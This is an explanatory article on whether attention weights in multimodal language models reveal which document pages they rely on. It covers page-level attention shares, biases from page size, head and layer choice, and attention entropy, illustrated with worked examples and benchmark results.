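# Whether attention weights show which document pages a multimodal language model relies on

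## How a model reads page images, and what relying on a page means

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and generates text. People often use one to answer questions about a document, such as a report or a contract, by supplying its pages as images and typing a question. As it writes the answer, the model computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly it draws on each part of its input at each step. Because every part of a page image belongs to a known page, researchers can add up the weights for each page, and many treat the totals as a record of which pages the model used. Whether they are right to do so depends a good deal on what "used" means.

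Suppose a model is given a 20-page annual report and asked, "What was the operating margin in 2023?" The figure, 12.4%, is in a table on page 7. The model answers correctly, and as it writes the number, 60% of its attention to page images falls on page 7. This shows that certain components of the model drew more from the positions holding page 7 than from those holding the other nineteen pages. Page 7 is also the page a human reader would pick, which a random guess would match one time in twenty. But the answer may not have come from page 7, since the same percentage may appear in the chairman's letter on page 2, or the report may have been in the model's training data. Testing whether the model relied on page 7 would require blanking that page and asking again.

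### From page image to tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. In text, a token is a word or part of one. *URaG* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to turn page images into tokens. A vision encoder, which is a network trained on images, processes each page, and a smaller component called the projector converts the result into vectors that the language model can accept. These vectors are the image tokens, and each represents a small patch of the page. An ordinary text tokenizer processes the question, and the model receives the image tokens, page by page, and the question's tokens as one sequence. Whether the pages or the question come first matters, and *MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) puts the pages first.

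The number of tokens per page depends on the page's resolution. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) caps each page at 501,760 pixels, or 456 image tokens, in its experiments, most of which use the open-weight model Qwen3-VL. Each token covers a square just over 30 pixels wide. On a page of ordinary print, that square holds perhaps half a dozen characters from each of two or three lines, so the "12.4%" in the table may well be split across two tokens. At this setting, the 20-page report becomes 9,120 image tokens, compared with about 15 tokens for the question.

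### Layers, heads and the attention formula

The sequence passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised one. Much of the computation inside a layer handles each position separately. Attention is the step that moves information between positions, so without it nothing on page 7 could affect the answer. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and compute separate sets of weights. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 58 heads as the top 5% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which implies about 1,150 heads in total.

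A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, by taking the dot product. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, to keep the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and these are the attention weights. Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

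softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose a token can attend to only three others, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. Softmax raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, giving weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is 0.67 of the first value vector plus 0.24 of the second plus 0.09 of the third. The value vector is the content a token passes on, and the weight only scales it. Because the weights must sum to 1, a head still spreads its full weight across the tokens when no page bears on the question.

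In models of this kind, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. When the pages come before the question, the tokens of page 7 can draw information from pages 1 to 6 but not from the question, while the question and answer tokens can draw on page 7. By the upper layers, the vector at a patch of page 7 may already contain information from earlier pages, so the attention weight on that patch can't be read as attention to page 7's printed content alone.

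### Prefill and decoding

The model works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt, pages and question together, and stores the keys and values of every token. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and compares each new token's query with the stored keys. The "12" and the "%" in the answer therefore have separate attention weights, which can be highest on different pages.

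For one generated token, about 1,150 heads each spread attention over 9,120 image tokens, producing more than ten million weights. A figure such as "60% on page 7" therefore depends on which tokens, layers and heads somebody chose to add together. Weights taken from the answer's tokens also miss some of the model's use of the pages, because the question's tokens attend to the pages during prefill, before any answer exists, and can carry a fact forward. Li and colleagues disabled the heads that attend most to the evidence and found that doing so in both prefill and decoding hurt performance much more than doing so in decoding alone. The model had evidently retrieved some of the evidence before it began the answer.

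### Attention, evidence and reliance

Three different facts about page 7 are in play, and each calls for a different kind of investigation.

Attention to a page is the weight inside the model that falls on the page's image tokens, usually given as a share of the weight on all pages. Evidence is a human judgement about a question and a document. Ma and colleagues call a page an evidence page if the answer requires at least one piece of evidence on it. Annotators decide this by reading, and the definition does not refer to any model. Reliance is a causal relation between a page and a particular model's answer to a particular question. The model relies on the page if removing or replacing the page's content changes the answer or the probability the model assigns to it.

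A model can easily attend to pages that are not evidence for its answer. If page 6 of the report has a 2022 table with the same layout as the 2023 one, the model may attend heavily to that page when answering a question about the 2023 figure, though no annotator would mark it as evidence.

Measurements show that the pages containing an answer can differ from the pages a model relies on. While building their benchmark, Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each question without the document and discarded the 94 it answered correctly. A page containing the answer to such a question may make no difference to a model that already knows it. Pages that annotators had not marked can also affect the model's answers. An experiment in *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* kept every annotated page in the input and added up to 18 unmarked pages. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell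 from 54.4% to 43.2%, and each increase in the number of pages made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so those answers depended on unmarked pages. The labels still reflect reliance to some extent, since removing a single annotated page from questions that need several cut accuracy from 39.2% to 18.5% or lower.

A model can put a lot of attention on a page without relying on it. If the margin appears on both page 2 and page 7 of the annual report, the model may put 60% of its attention on page 7 and still give the same answer with page 7 blanked, because it can read the margin on page 2. Only blanking both pages would change the answer. Content with a small attention weight can also matter a great deal. The line "all figures in thousands" takes up only a few tokens, but without it the model may report revenue a thousand times too small. Li and colleagues, citing earlier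 studies, note that raw attention is not by itself a causal explanation, and they test the attention heads they study by switching them off.

### Where the evidence labels come from

To score an attention readout, researchers need documents whose evidence is already marked. *SlideVQA* (Tanaka, Nishida and colleagues, 2023) contains questions that crowd workers wrote about slide decks, each cut to its first 20 slides. For MMLongBench-Doc, ten researchers who had or were working towards a doctorate wrote or revised questions about long PDFs such as financial reports, academic papers and brochures. For *MMDocIR*, Dong, Chang and colleagues (2025) took 794 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 864 from DocBench, checked or created the page labels by hand, and drew boxes around the paragraph, table or figure that holds the evidence.

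| Benchmark | Pages per question | Questions | Questions needing several pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlideVQA | 20 | 14,484 | 13.9% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 47.5 on average | 1,082 | 33.7% |
| MMDocIR | 65.1 on average | 1,658 | 18.9% |

In MMLongBench-Doc, a further 20.6% of the questions have no answer in the document and therefore no evidence page. A readout that strongly favors one page is wrong for these questions.

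Some page labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues corrected 21.3% of the page labels they reviewed from MMLongBench-Doc. Common errors were counting pages from 1 when the dataset counts from 0, and leaving out pages on questions that need more than one. With an off-by-one label, a correct readout for page 7 would count as a miss. Careful labelling can do better. Two groups of annotators for MMDocIR labelled the same 400 questions, and their page labels agreed with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 95.2 out of 100.

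Two 2026 revisions of MMLongBench-Doc fixed further errors, mostly in the questions and answers. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, corrected 106 annotations and removed ten questions that came with the wrong document, so no page could have been the right one. *How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) describes a separate revision that changed 251 examples and removed 16. Anyone reporting an MMLongBench-Doc score therefore needs to say which version they used.

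Even a correct page label gives incomplete information about the evidence. For most of SlideVQA, a worker chose one slide and wrote a question from it, and that slide became the labeled evidence. Tanaka and colleagues describe no search of the other nineteen slides for the same fact in this step. If slide 7 is the labeled slide and slide 2 repeats what it shows, a model that attends to slide 2 counts as mistaken. Workers made the questions that need several slides by editing simpler ones, for instance by replacing "North" with "the region with 70% of journals", so that a reader has to look up the region first. Ma and colleagues found shortcuts in questions of this type that make one of the pages enough, in which case the label includes an unnecessary page. When a label lists several pages, it also doesn't show how much each one contributes.

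### Why a page-level signal is wanted

Models still get many of these questions wrong. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026) gave models every page of the MMLongBench-Doc documents as images. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.7%, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.8%. Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.5% when it could search the document and open pages itself. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show the best that models can do in 2026. But people run models like these on their own documents, where they have good reason to check the answer and would like to know which page to open.

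In *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering*, Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) define the task as producing an answer and, optionally, a set of evidence sources. They also warn that a system can reach a correct answer through unreliable steps. This is a reason to check the pages even when the answer looks right.

Reading every page takes more computation and can lower accuracy. *AVIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models on whole documents and on the correct page alone. Both did markedly worse with the whole document once it ran past three pages. The paper's method scores each page with a small separate network and passes on only the promising ones. On the benchmark MP-DocVQA, this cut the number of pages by 70%, and the answer score went from 84.05 with every page to 84.58. Ak and colleagues found that sending five retrieved pages took between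 a seventh and a quarter of the tokens needed to send them all. Shi and colleagues drop pages inside the model, after its sixth layer, which saves 44% to 56% of the computation on inputs of 20 to 100 pages.

All of these systems choose pages with a scorer trained to match questions to content. Attention weights are attractive because the model already produces them without extra training, although fast implementations do not normally store them, so a researcher has to request them.

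However, these uses require different things from a page score. A cited page has to support the answer, whether or not the model relied on it. A page can be discarded safely only if the answer does not rely on it, and a reader who suspects that the model answered from memory also needs to know whether the answer relied on the pages. Attention weights measure neither support nor reliance directly, so their value for each use depends on how closely they track the one it requires.

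## From attention weights to a score for each page

A single generated token has more than ten million attention weights, but a reader deciding which page to open needs one score per page. In the appendix to *URaG*, Shi and colleagues give a short calculation that turns the weights into these scores. They used it to study how two models spread attention over documents, and several later page scores sum the weights in nearly the same way.

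### The calculation

Take one layer of the model and one generated token, g. For each head h in the layer, Aₕ(g, v) is the attention weight from g to the image token v. Shi and colleagues add these weights over all the image tokens of page i and over all the layer's heads:

wᵢ = Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(g, v), where v runs over the image tokens of page i

They then divide by the total for all pages:

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

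The result, pᵢ, is the page attention share, and the shares of all the pages sum to 1.

Suppose a layer has two heads and the document has three pages. Head A puts 60% of its weight on the pages, split evenly among them. Head B puts 90% of its weight on text, such as the question and the words of the answer so far, and most of the remaining 10% on page 2.

| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
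| Head A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Head B | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Page total, w | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.21 | |
| Page attention share, p | 30% | 40% | 30% | |

The page totals add up to 0.70, and dividing each by 0.70 gives the last row. Each head's entry for a page is a sum over that page's image tokens, so it doesn't show how attention is distributed within the page. Head B's 0.08 on page 2 could be 0.05 on the patch that holds a figure plus tiny amounts elsewhere, or it could be spread evenly over the whole page.

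The arithmetic is easy, but it involves several choices, and a different choice can change the shares or even the order of the pages.

### Large pages and small pages

Scoring each page by the sum of its tokens' attention weights favors pages with more image tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 1,000-token page and a 250-token page, each token gets 1/1,250 of the weight, and the larger page gets 80% of the total only because it has more tokens.

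*Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how InternVL3.5, an open-weight model family, cuts each image into 1 to 12 blocks depending on its shape, with 256 tokens per block. One page can therefore have 12 times as many tokens as another. If every token got equal attention, the 12-block page would get 92% of the attention paid to the two pages.

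Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of length on scores for text passages in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*. They collected more than 4,000 search examples in which the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. When they added up attention over all heads, the relevant passage outscored the long one in 27% of cases with Mistral 7B and 31% with Llama 3.1 8B, both below the 50% expected by chance. Subtracting the attention each passage received when the query was just "N/A" raised the figures to 57% and 59%. That correction also removes other kinds of attention that don't depend on the question, so length may not account for the whole improvement.

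Taking the mean over a page's tokens instead gives the two pages equal scores when attention is even, but it penalizes a large page whose evidence takes up little of the page. Suppose one table cell on the 1,000-token page gets a weight of 0.10, one cell on the 250-token page gets 0.05, and everything else gets almost nothing. The large page then scores about twice as high as the small page under the sum, but only about half as high under the mean.

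*AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026) averages the attention weights across heads, then scores each paragraph by the highest weight that any of its tokens receives. A long stretch of irrelevant content therefore adds little to the score, but a single token with an unusually high weight can decide the ranking, and a longer page has more chances to contain one.

If every page has the same number of image tokens, the sum and the mean give identical shares, so the simplest remedy is to render all pages at one size when the documents allow it.

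### Which heads and which layer

Pooling the heads, as Shi and colleagues do, gives the most influence to heads that put a lot of weight on images. In the example, page 2 gets 33% of head A's page weight and 80% of head B's, but its pooled share is only 40% because head B puts much less weight on the pages than head A does. Computing the shares separately for each head and then averaging them gives 57%. This isn't clearly better, because a head that puts a thousandth of its weight on the pages would then count as much as head A, and the way it divides that weight among the pages may be noise.

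Most heads are also poor at finding the right image. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,152 heads in each of four models by ranking five or six photographs according to the attention each head gave them. The median head ranked the right photograph first 20% to 22% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. Pooling mixes these heads with the few good ones.

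Even so, the pooled score identifies evidence pages fairly well. Li and colleagues ranked the pages of MMDocIR documents by attention pooled across all the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, and an evidence page came first for 61.2% of questions. The strongest purpose-built retriever they tested reached 57.1%. Using only selected heads improved the pooled result by about three percentage points. Their score averages attention from the question's tokens, so the result doesn't show that attention from the answer's tokens would work as well.

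The formula gives a separate set of shares for each layer, so someone has to choose which layer to report. Fu and colleagues tested text models on questions that need several steps. In Llama 3.2 3B, only certain layers ranked the right paragraphs near the top, and most of these were in the second half of the model. Earlier layers did better on the paragraph for the first step, while later layers did better on paragraphs that depend on the first step's answer. If document models behave similarly, then for a question about "the region with 70% of journals", one layer might give the highest score to the page that identifies the region and another to the page with the answer. A score from a single layer could then miss one of the two pages.

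The best layer also varies between models. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best result will overstate how well the method works on new documents. Choosing the layer on one set of labeled questions and testing it on another avoids this.

### Attention that falls on text

Dividing by the total for all pages discards the attention that falls on text. This makes the shares easy to compare between questions, but it hides how much attention the pages received in total. If all the page weights in the example were a hundred times smaller, with the difference going to text, the shares would still be 30%, 40% and 30%. A model writing an answer almost entirely from its own previous words could therefore produce the same page shares as one relying heavily on the pages.

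It therefore helps to give the undivided total as well. In the example, the pages receive 0.70 from two heads out of a possible 2.00, which is 35% of the layer's attention.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, note that raw page scores have small and variable ranges. To train a model on them, they subtract the lowest score in each training example, divide by the gap between the highest and the lowest, and multiply by a constant. Before multiplying by the constant, the three pages in the example would score 0, 1 and 0. This rescaling keeps the ranking, which is what their training needs, but makes page 2's modest lead look complete. The rescaled scores are therefore unsuitable for judging how strongly a model favored a page.

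Some systems supply each page's extracted text alongside its image. The formula counts only image tokens, so if a model read the 12.4% margin from page 7's text, its attention to that text would not count toward page 7's score. Adding each page's text tokens to its total would include this attention, but it would also give pages with a lot of text a further advantage.

### Answers with several tokens

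The formula in *URaG* covers a single generated token, but most answers have several. The paper does not specify how Shi and colleagues combined them, and the order of the steps matters.

Suppose the answer contains the tokens "12" and "%". The "12" puts 0.40 of its attention, averaged over the heads, on page 7 and 0.10 on the other pages combined. The "%" puts 0.01 on page 7 and 0.04 on the others. Page 7's share is 80% for the first token and 20% for the second, so averaging the shares gives 50%. Adding the weights before dividing gives 0.41 out of 0.55, or about 75%. The second method gives less influence to a token that hardly attends to the pages, which seems sensible for a percent sign.

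In a full sentence such as "The operating margin in 2023 was 12.4%", the words before the figure outnumber the figure's own tokens, so either average may mostly reflect attention from those words. Reproducing a page score requires knowing which tokens went into it.

### Where each page begins and ends

To score each page, the researcher must know which image tokens belong to it. If this mapping is wrong, the calculation still runs without an error message but assigns attention to the wrong page.

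How to match image tokens to pages depends on how the model turns images into tokens, and Sun and colleagues describe a method for each model family they study. For LLaVA-OneVision, which gives every image the same number of tokens, they list the positions of all the image tokens in order and divide the list into equal pieces, one per page. With 5,000 image tokens and 20 pages, each page has 250 tokens, so page 7 has image tokens 1,501 to 1,750.

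InternVL3.5 pages differ in their number of image tokens, so finding where each page starts requires a running total. Suppose three pages take 1, 6 and 2 blocks, or 256, 1,536 and 512 tokens. Page 2 starts after the first 256 image tokens and page 3 after the first 1,792. Cutting the same 2,304 tokens into equal pieces of 768 would assign 512 of page 2's tokens to page 1 and another 256 to page 3. If attention were spread evenly over the tokens, page 2's share would then appear to be 33% instead of 67%.

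For Qwen3-VL, which compresses each image by an amount that depends on its dimensions, Sun and colleagues add a text marker before and after the evidence page. They then convert the whole input to tokens and take those between the markers, which avoids having to predict how many tokens the page produces. If the markers are still in the input when the model runs, the model may attend to the evidence page because it is the only one with markers around it. Putting the same markers around every page would remove this difference.

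The number of tokens per image varies between models, even under the same size limit. Park and colleagues limited images to 448 × 448 pixels for all their models. An image took 256 tokens in InternVL3.5 but about 192 in Qwen3-VL, which preserves the image's proportions and rounds each side to a multiple of 32 pixels. It is safest to read the counts from the model's own image processor.

### Getting hold of the weights

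People who use a closed model through a company's app or API generally receive only its output, so they cannot compute a page attention share. Tran and colleagues tested only open models because their method requires the attention scores of every layer and head.

With open models, the difficulty is that the attention weights usually aren't stored. Most people run these models with FlashAttention, a fast implementation that works through the sequence in blocks. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a system for running language models, describes how FlashAttention multiplies each block's scores into the output and then discards them. Discarding them saves memory. The 20-page report in the earlier example comes to about 9,135 tokens with its question, so a full table of weights for one head has about 83 million entries. With 32 heads in each of 36 layers, and two bytes for each weight, storing every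 table would take roughly 190 gigabytes.

A page score needs much less than that. For one generated token, it uses a single row of each table, or about 21 megabytes for the whole model. Researchers have found several ways to obtain only the part they need.

One option is to use a slower attention implementation that keeps the weights only in the layers of interest. *AudioTETRIS* (2026), a method for shortening the input of audio models, does this and uses FlashAttention in the other layers.

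Park and colleagues don't change the model's own computation. They record the queries and keys as they come out of the learned matrices, then use them to recompute the attention weights for one position. These weights are closely related to the model's own but can differ from them, because the recomputation omits whatever the model does to the queries and keys afterwards, such as encoding their positions in the sequence. Park and colleagues call their version a proxy, and it ranks images well, but anyone who wants the weights the model actually used would need to include the missing steps.

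A neater method appears in *AdaptInfer* (2025) and *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026), which both use attention to decide which image tokens a model can drop. If a second pass keeps the same queries and keys but replaces the value vectors with a matrix of ones and zeros, each head's output consists of sums of weights. For page scores, that matrix, S, would have one column for each page, with a 1 in the row of every token that belongs to the page. The fast code would then compute

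softmax(QKᵀ / √d) S

and the entry for token g and page i would be exactly the head's contribution to wᵢ. For a 20-page document this means 20 numbers for each token in each head, and the full table never has to exist.

*OrigaMI* replaces the FlashAttention code with a version that exports every weight above a chosen threshold. Since the weights from one token sum to 1, at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, which keeps the output small. The threshold suits a search for sharp peaks but can distort page totals. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 9,120 image tokens gives each about 0.0001, so with a threshold of 0.01 none of these weights would be exported and every page would get a total of zero from that head.

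Some layers cannot attend to most of the pages. Gemma 3, an open-weight model family from Google, mixes ordinary layers with sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. At 256 tokens a page, a window of 1,024 tokens covers about four pages. In such a layer, the last few pages of a 20-page document receive all the page attention regardless of the question, so including the layer in a pooled score would favor those pages. Li and colleagues used only the layers without a window.

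Li and colleagues split very long documents into groups of at most 200 pages and scored each group separately. A page's attention share is relative to the other pages in the same input, so shares from different groups also can't be compared directly. An unremarkable page can have a high share because it was grouped with blank ones.

### How well the score ranks pages

Shi and colleagues tested the calculation on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, using questions from two long-document benchmarks. For every layer, they ranked the pages by the attention each received and measured how accurately the ranking identified the evidence pages.

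Accuracy was low in the first three layers, where attention was spread fairly evenly over the pages. It rose between about layer 3 and layer 20, stayed high until layer 34, and dipped slightly in the last two layers. The entropy of the shares moved in roughly the opposite direction. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so they show a trend but not how often the best layer was right.

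The same region of the network stands out in newer models. Park and colleagues found that the heads best at picking the right image peaked at layer 21 of 36 in all four Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models they tested. The agreement isn't limited to documents, since their images were photographs, or to one way of measuring attention.

The conditions were easier than real use in one respect, because Shi and colleagues saved computation by cutting every document of more than 10 pages to 10 consecutive pages. If one page holds the evidence, a random guess is right one time in 10, compared with about one in 48 for a document of average length in MMLongBench-Doc. A long document also has more pages that resemble the right one.

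They also limited each Qwen2.5-VL page to 200,704 pixels, and each InternVL2.5 page to one block, so a page had about 256 image tokens. An A4 page at that size measures roughly 377 by 533 pixels, and a line of 10-point type is about six pixels high. The small print was barely legible, so the models may have had to identify many pages by their headings, layout and large figures. The limit also made the pages nearly equal in token count, so page size probably had little effect on the ranking. Page size could affect the ranking if the same formula were applied to full-resolution pages of mixed sizes.

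### Why URaG selects pages by hidden states

Although Shi and colleagues found that attention locates evidence, they built their page selector on hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. For each question token, the method finds the image token on the page whose vector has the largest dot product with the question token's vector, then adds up these largest dot products to score the page. In the plots, this ranking became consistently accurate at around layer 12, earlier than the attention ranking, and it varied less from layer to layer.

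Selecting pages at an earlier layer saves more computation, because every layer before the selection has to process all the pages. *URaG* selects five pages after layer 6, using a small trained component that converts the hidden states into shorter vectors and compares them. The 3-billion-parameter version ranked an evidence page first for 92.1% of SlideVQA questions and 63.0% of MMLongBench-Doc questions.

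These figures don't measure how much better hidden states are than attention, because the selector was trained for the task and the attention scores in the layer study were not. Training improves attention too. When Wang and colleagues trained selected heads of Qwen3-VL-8B to favor the right pages, the share of MMDocIR questions that had an evidence page ranked first rose by 6.03 percentage points.

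On SlideVQA, *URaG* ranked an evidence page first more often when it selected pages after layer 18 than after layer 6 (93.5% versus 92.1%), but the proportion of answers that exactly matched the reference was lower (62.3% versus 63.8%). Shi and colleagues attribute this to early selection leaving the model more layers in which to reason over the smaller set of pages. The difference is small, but it shows that better page ranking does not guarantee better answers, even within one system.

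In the layer study, Shi and colleagues compared attention with evidence labels. They did not test reliance, for example by blanking the page with the highest share of attention and checking whether the answer changed.

*URaG* discards pages when it runs, but its selector chooses them by their hidden states, so its results don't test the attention ranking. Adding the trained selector to an otherwise unchanged 3-billion-parameter model raised its SlideVQA score from 59.1% to 62.1%, so for most questions the later layers evidently didn't need the discarded pages. However, the question's tokens had attended to every page before the selection, so they could still hold information from a discarded one.

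## Entropy across pages as a sign of focused or diffuse reading

A 20-page report has 20 page attention shares for each layer and each word of the answer, too many to compare by eye. Researchers often reduce each set of shares to one number, the attention entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread across the pages. It is low when a few pages have most of the attention and high when many pages have similar amounts. A low value doesn't establish that the model has found the right page, because attention can be concentrated on the wrong one, and a high value doesn't establish that it hasn't.

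### Calculating the entropy

If pᵢ is the attention share of page i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A page with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. All the figures below use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 when one page has all the attention and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n pages have equal shares.

Suppose four pages have attention shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy terms are 0.307, 0.322, 0.230 and 0.230, which add up to 1.09 nats. The maximum for four pages is log 4, or 1.39 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of pages, which is easier to picture. Here it is about 3, so the attention is as spread out as if three pages shared it equally.

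The effective number can mislead when one page gets much more attention than each of many others. In the annual report, page 7 has 60% of the page attention. If the other nineteen pages split the remaining 40% equally, the entropy is 1.85 and the effective number is 6.4. That suggests about six pages with similar shares, but page 7 has more than 28 times the share of any other page. Reporting the largest share alongside the entropy helps prevent this misreading.

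Some papers also use "entropy" for the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token, which is a different quantity.

### Documents of different lengths

Maximum entropy grows with the number of pages, so raw values from documents of different lengths are not comparable. Even attention over four pages gives 1.39, which is lower than the 1.85 for the annual report, where one page clearly leads. Dividing each value by log n, where n is the number of pages, gives 1 for the four pages and 0.62 for the report, so the more even attention has the higher value.

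Shi and colleagues plotted entropy for each layer of their models without dividing by log n. The maximum entropy is 2.30 for documents at their 10-page limit and lower for shorter ones. This should not create a trend across layers, because every layer is measured on the same documents. However, the height of their curve is a poor guide to the entropy for another set of documents.

Dividing by log n also leaves part of the length effect in place. Suppose page 7 always draws 28.5 times as much attention as each other page, and only the number of other pages changes:

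| Pages | Share of page 7 | Entropy | Effective pages | Entropy divided by log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 0.42 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 60% | 1.85 | 6.4 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 22% | 4.10 | 60 | 0.89 |

The preference for page 7 over any other single page is the same in all three rows, but the normalized entropy nearly triples. Attention weights must sum to 1, so each extra page slightly reduces page 7's share, an effect called dilution.

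In *BEE-RAG*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured attention entropy over the input tokens in text models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The entropy rose as they increased the number of documents from 3 to 30. They also derived how fast it should rise if the scores that enter the softmax behave like random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This describes a head whose scores are unrelated to the question. Without their correction, the entropy is then roughly log n − ½, where n is the number of tokens, so the effective number of tokens is about 61% of the total at any input length. The measured rise was well below the 2.3 nats that this formula gives for a tenfold increase in length, so real attention was more selective than the formula predicts.

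In *DocPrune*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) speed up a model by discarding page-image tokens it doesn't need. One step drops every image token whose attention from the last token in the sequence falls below a threshold. They settled on thresholds of 0.5 for one page, 0.25 for two pages and 0.075 for four, and explain in a supplement that attention scores become more dispersed as the number of image tokens increases.

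The direction fits dilution, but the exact values mean little. With one page, every tested threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 gave an F1 score between 31.8 and 32.0, and several other settings changed along with the page count. The thresholds also apply to scores on some scale other than attention shares, which sum to 1. In one example the method kept 168 image tokens from a single page, whereas at most two shares could reach 0.5.

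### Pooling heads before or after

The result also depends on whether the heads are combined before or after calculating the entropy. Suppose two heads have equal total page attention, but one puts it all on page 2 and the other puts it all on page 7. Each head has an entropy of 0. Adding their weights first gives each page half of the total, so the pooled entropy is log 2, or 0.69. Two heads that each divided their attention equally between the two pages would give the same pooled value.

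Shi and colleagues add the heads' attention together before computing entropy. A high point on their curve could therefore come from heads that each spread attention over the whole document, or from heads that each concentrate on a different page. If each head is weighted by its total attention to the pages, the pooled entropy is never lower than the average of the heads' own entropies. The gap between the two measures how much the heads differ in their attention across pages, so reporting both would distinguish these cases.

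Heads differ a great deal in entropy. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots the entropy of individual heads in text models, calculated over tokens. In some heads it stayed below about 0.00001, which means that more than 99.9999% of the weight fell on a single token each time. In others it varied with the attending token. If a head of the first type always attends to the same token, and that token belongs to a page image, the head adds the same amount to that page's total whatever the question.

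Pooling attention across the words of an answer raises the same problem. If a sentence compares the 2023 margin on page 7 with the 2022 margin on page 6, the model may attend to only one page as it generates each figure, but the pooled attention would look divided between the two.

### How entropy changes through the layers

In Shi and colleagues' plots, entropy was high in the first three layers and then fell, with fluctuations, until about layer 20. It stayed low until layer 34 and rose again in the last two layers. They interpret this as a human-like way of reading, in which the model skims the whole document, narrows its search, reads the relevant pages closely and finally looks back over everything to check the answer.

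The close reading has the best support, because the page ranking improved as entropy fell. Attention was therefore gathering on the right pages, not just on fewer of them. The comparison with a human reader is less convincing about the order of events, because the model runs through all its layers for every token it generates. The curve therefore describes the production of a single token, such as "%", and a final check would have to be repeated for each token.

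The high entropy in the early layers has a simpler possible explanation. At that depth, the vector for the latest token contains little beyond the token itself and its position. A query computed from it doesn't match any particular page strongly, and softmax turns the similar scores into similar weights. We would therefore expect high entropy before the model has computed which information is relevant.

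Choi and colleagues found evidence that fits this explanation. They removed 90% of the tokens at one layer at a time, choosing them either by attention or at random. The two methods did equally well in the early layers, but selection by attention improved sharply after layer 15 and worked best around layer 20. These results don't rule out skimming, since a model could form a general impression of a document without favoring particular tokens.

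An experiment with a text model casts some doubt on the value of such an impression. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) halved early-layer attention to retrieved passages, strengthened early-layer attention among the question's tokens, and strengthened the link between the question and the generated answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions whose passages included irrelevant ones. The three changes were tested together, so the gain may not be due to the reduced early attention. But if broad early reading of the passages were essential, halving that attention should have lowered accuracy.

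The final check is the weakest part of the interpretation, because entropy also rises in the late layers when there is nothing to check. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) studied models that caption photographs, sometimes with example images and captions in the input. Entropy over all tokens, including text, was highest in the early layers, fell sharply, rose and fell in the middle layers, and rose again near the end. This pattern changed little with the number of examples. Replacing the example images with black rectangles also did not substantially change how the models distributed attention, which suggests that much of the pattern depends on the layout of the input.

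Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found a late rise in entropy with only one image in the input, so the model had no other pages to go back to. In LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, entropy over the image's patches fell by about 2.5 nats at layer 2, then stayed nearly constant until it rose by about 1 nat at the final layer. In another model, PaliGemma, entropy declined steadily.

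The results of *URaG* also suggest that a final check of the whole document isn't necessary, because accuracy rose even though the last two layers couldn't return to the discarded pages. Checking those pages might still have helped on some questions, with the gain from removing distracting pages outweighing the loss. Blocking attention to the pages only in the last two layers would test this directly, but Shi and colleagues did not do so.

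### What the number leaves out

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which pages they belong to. If page 6, with its 2022 table, had 60% of the attention and page 7 had one of the small shares, the entropy would still be 1.85. A model that concentrates its attention on the wrong year's table therefore gets the same score as one that concentrates it on the right one. Labels for the evidence pages would distinguish the two, but a user with a new document doesn't have them.

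Low entropy can also be a bad sign when a question needs several pages. If three pages each hold a necessary figure, equal attention to all three gives an entropy of 1.10, while attention to only one gives 0. Treating low entropy as a sign of better reading would rank the second case higher.

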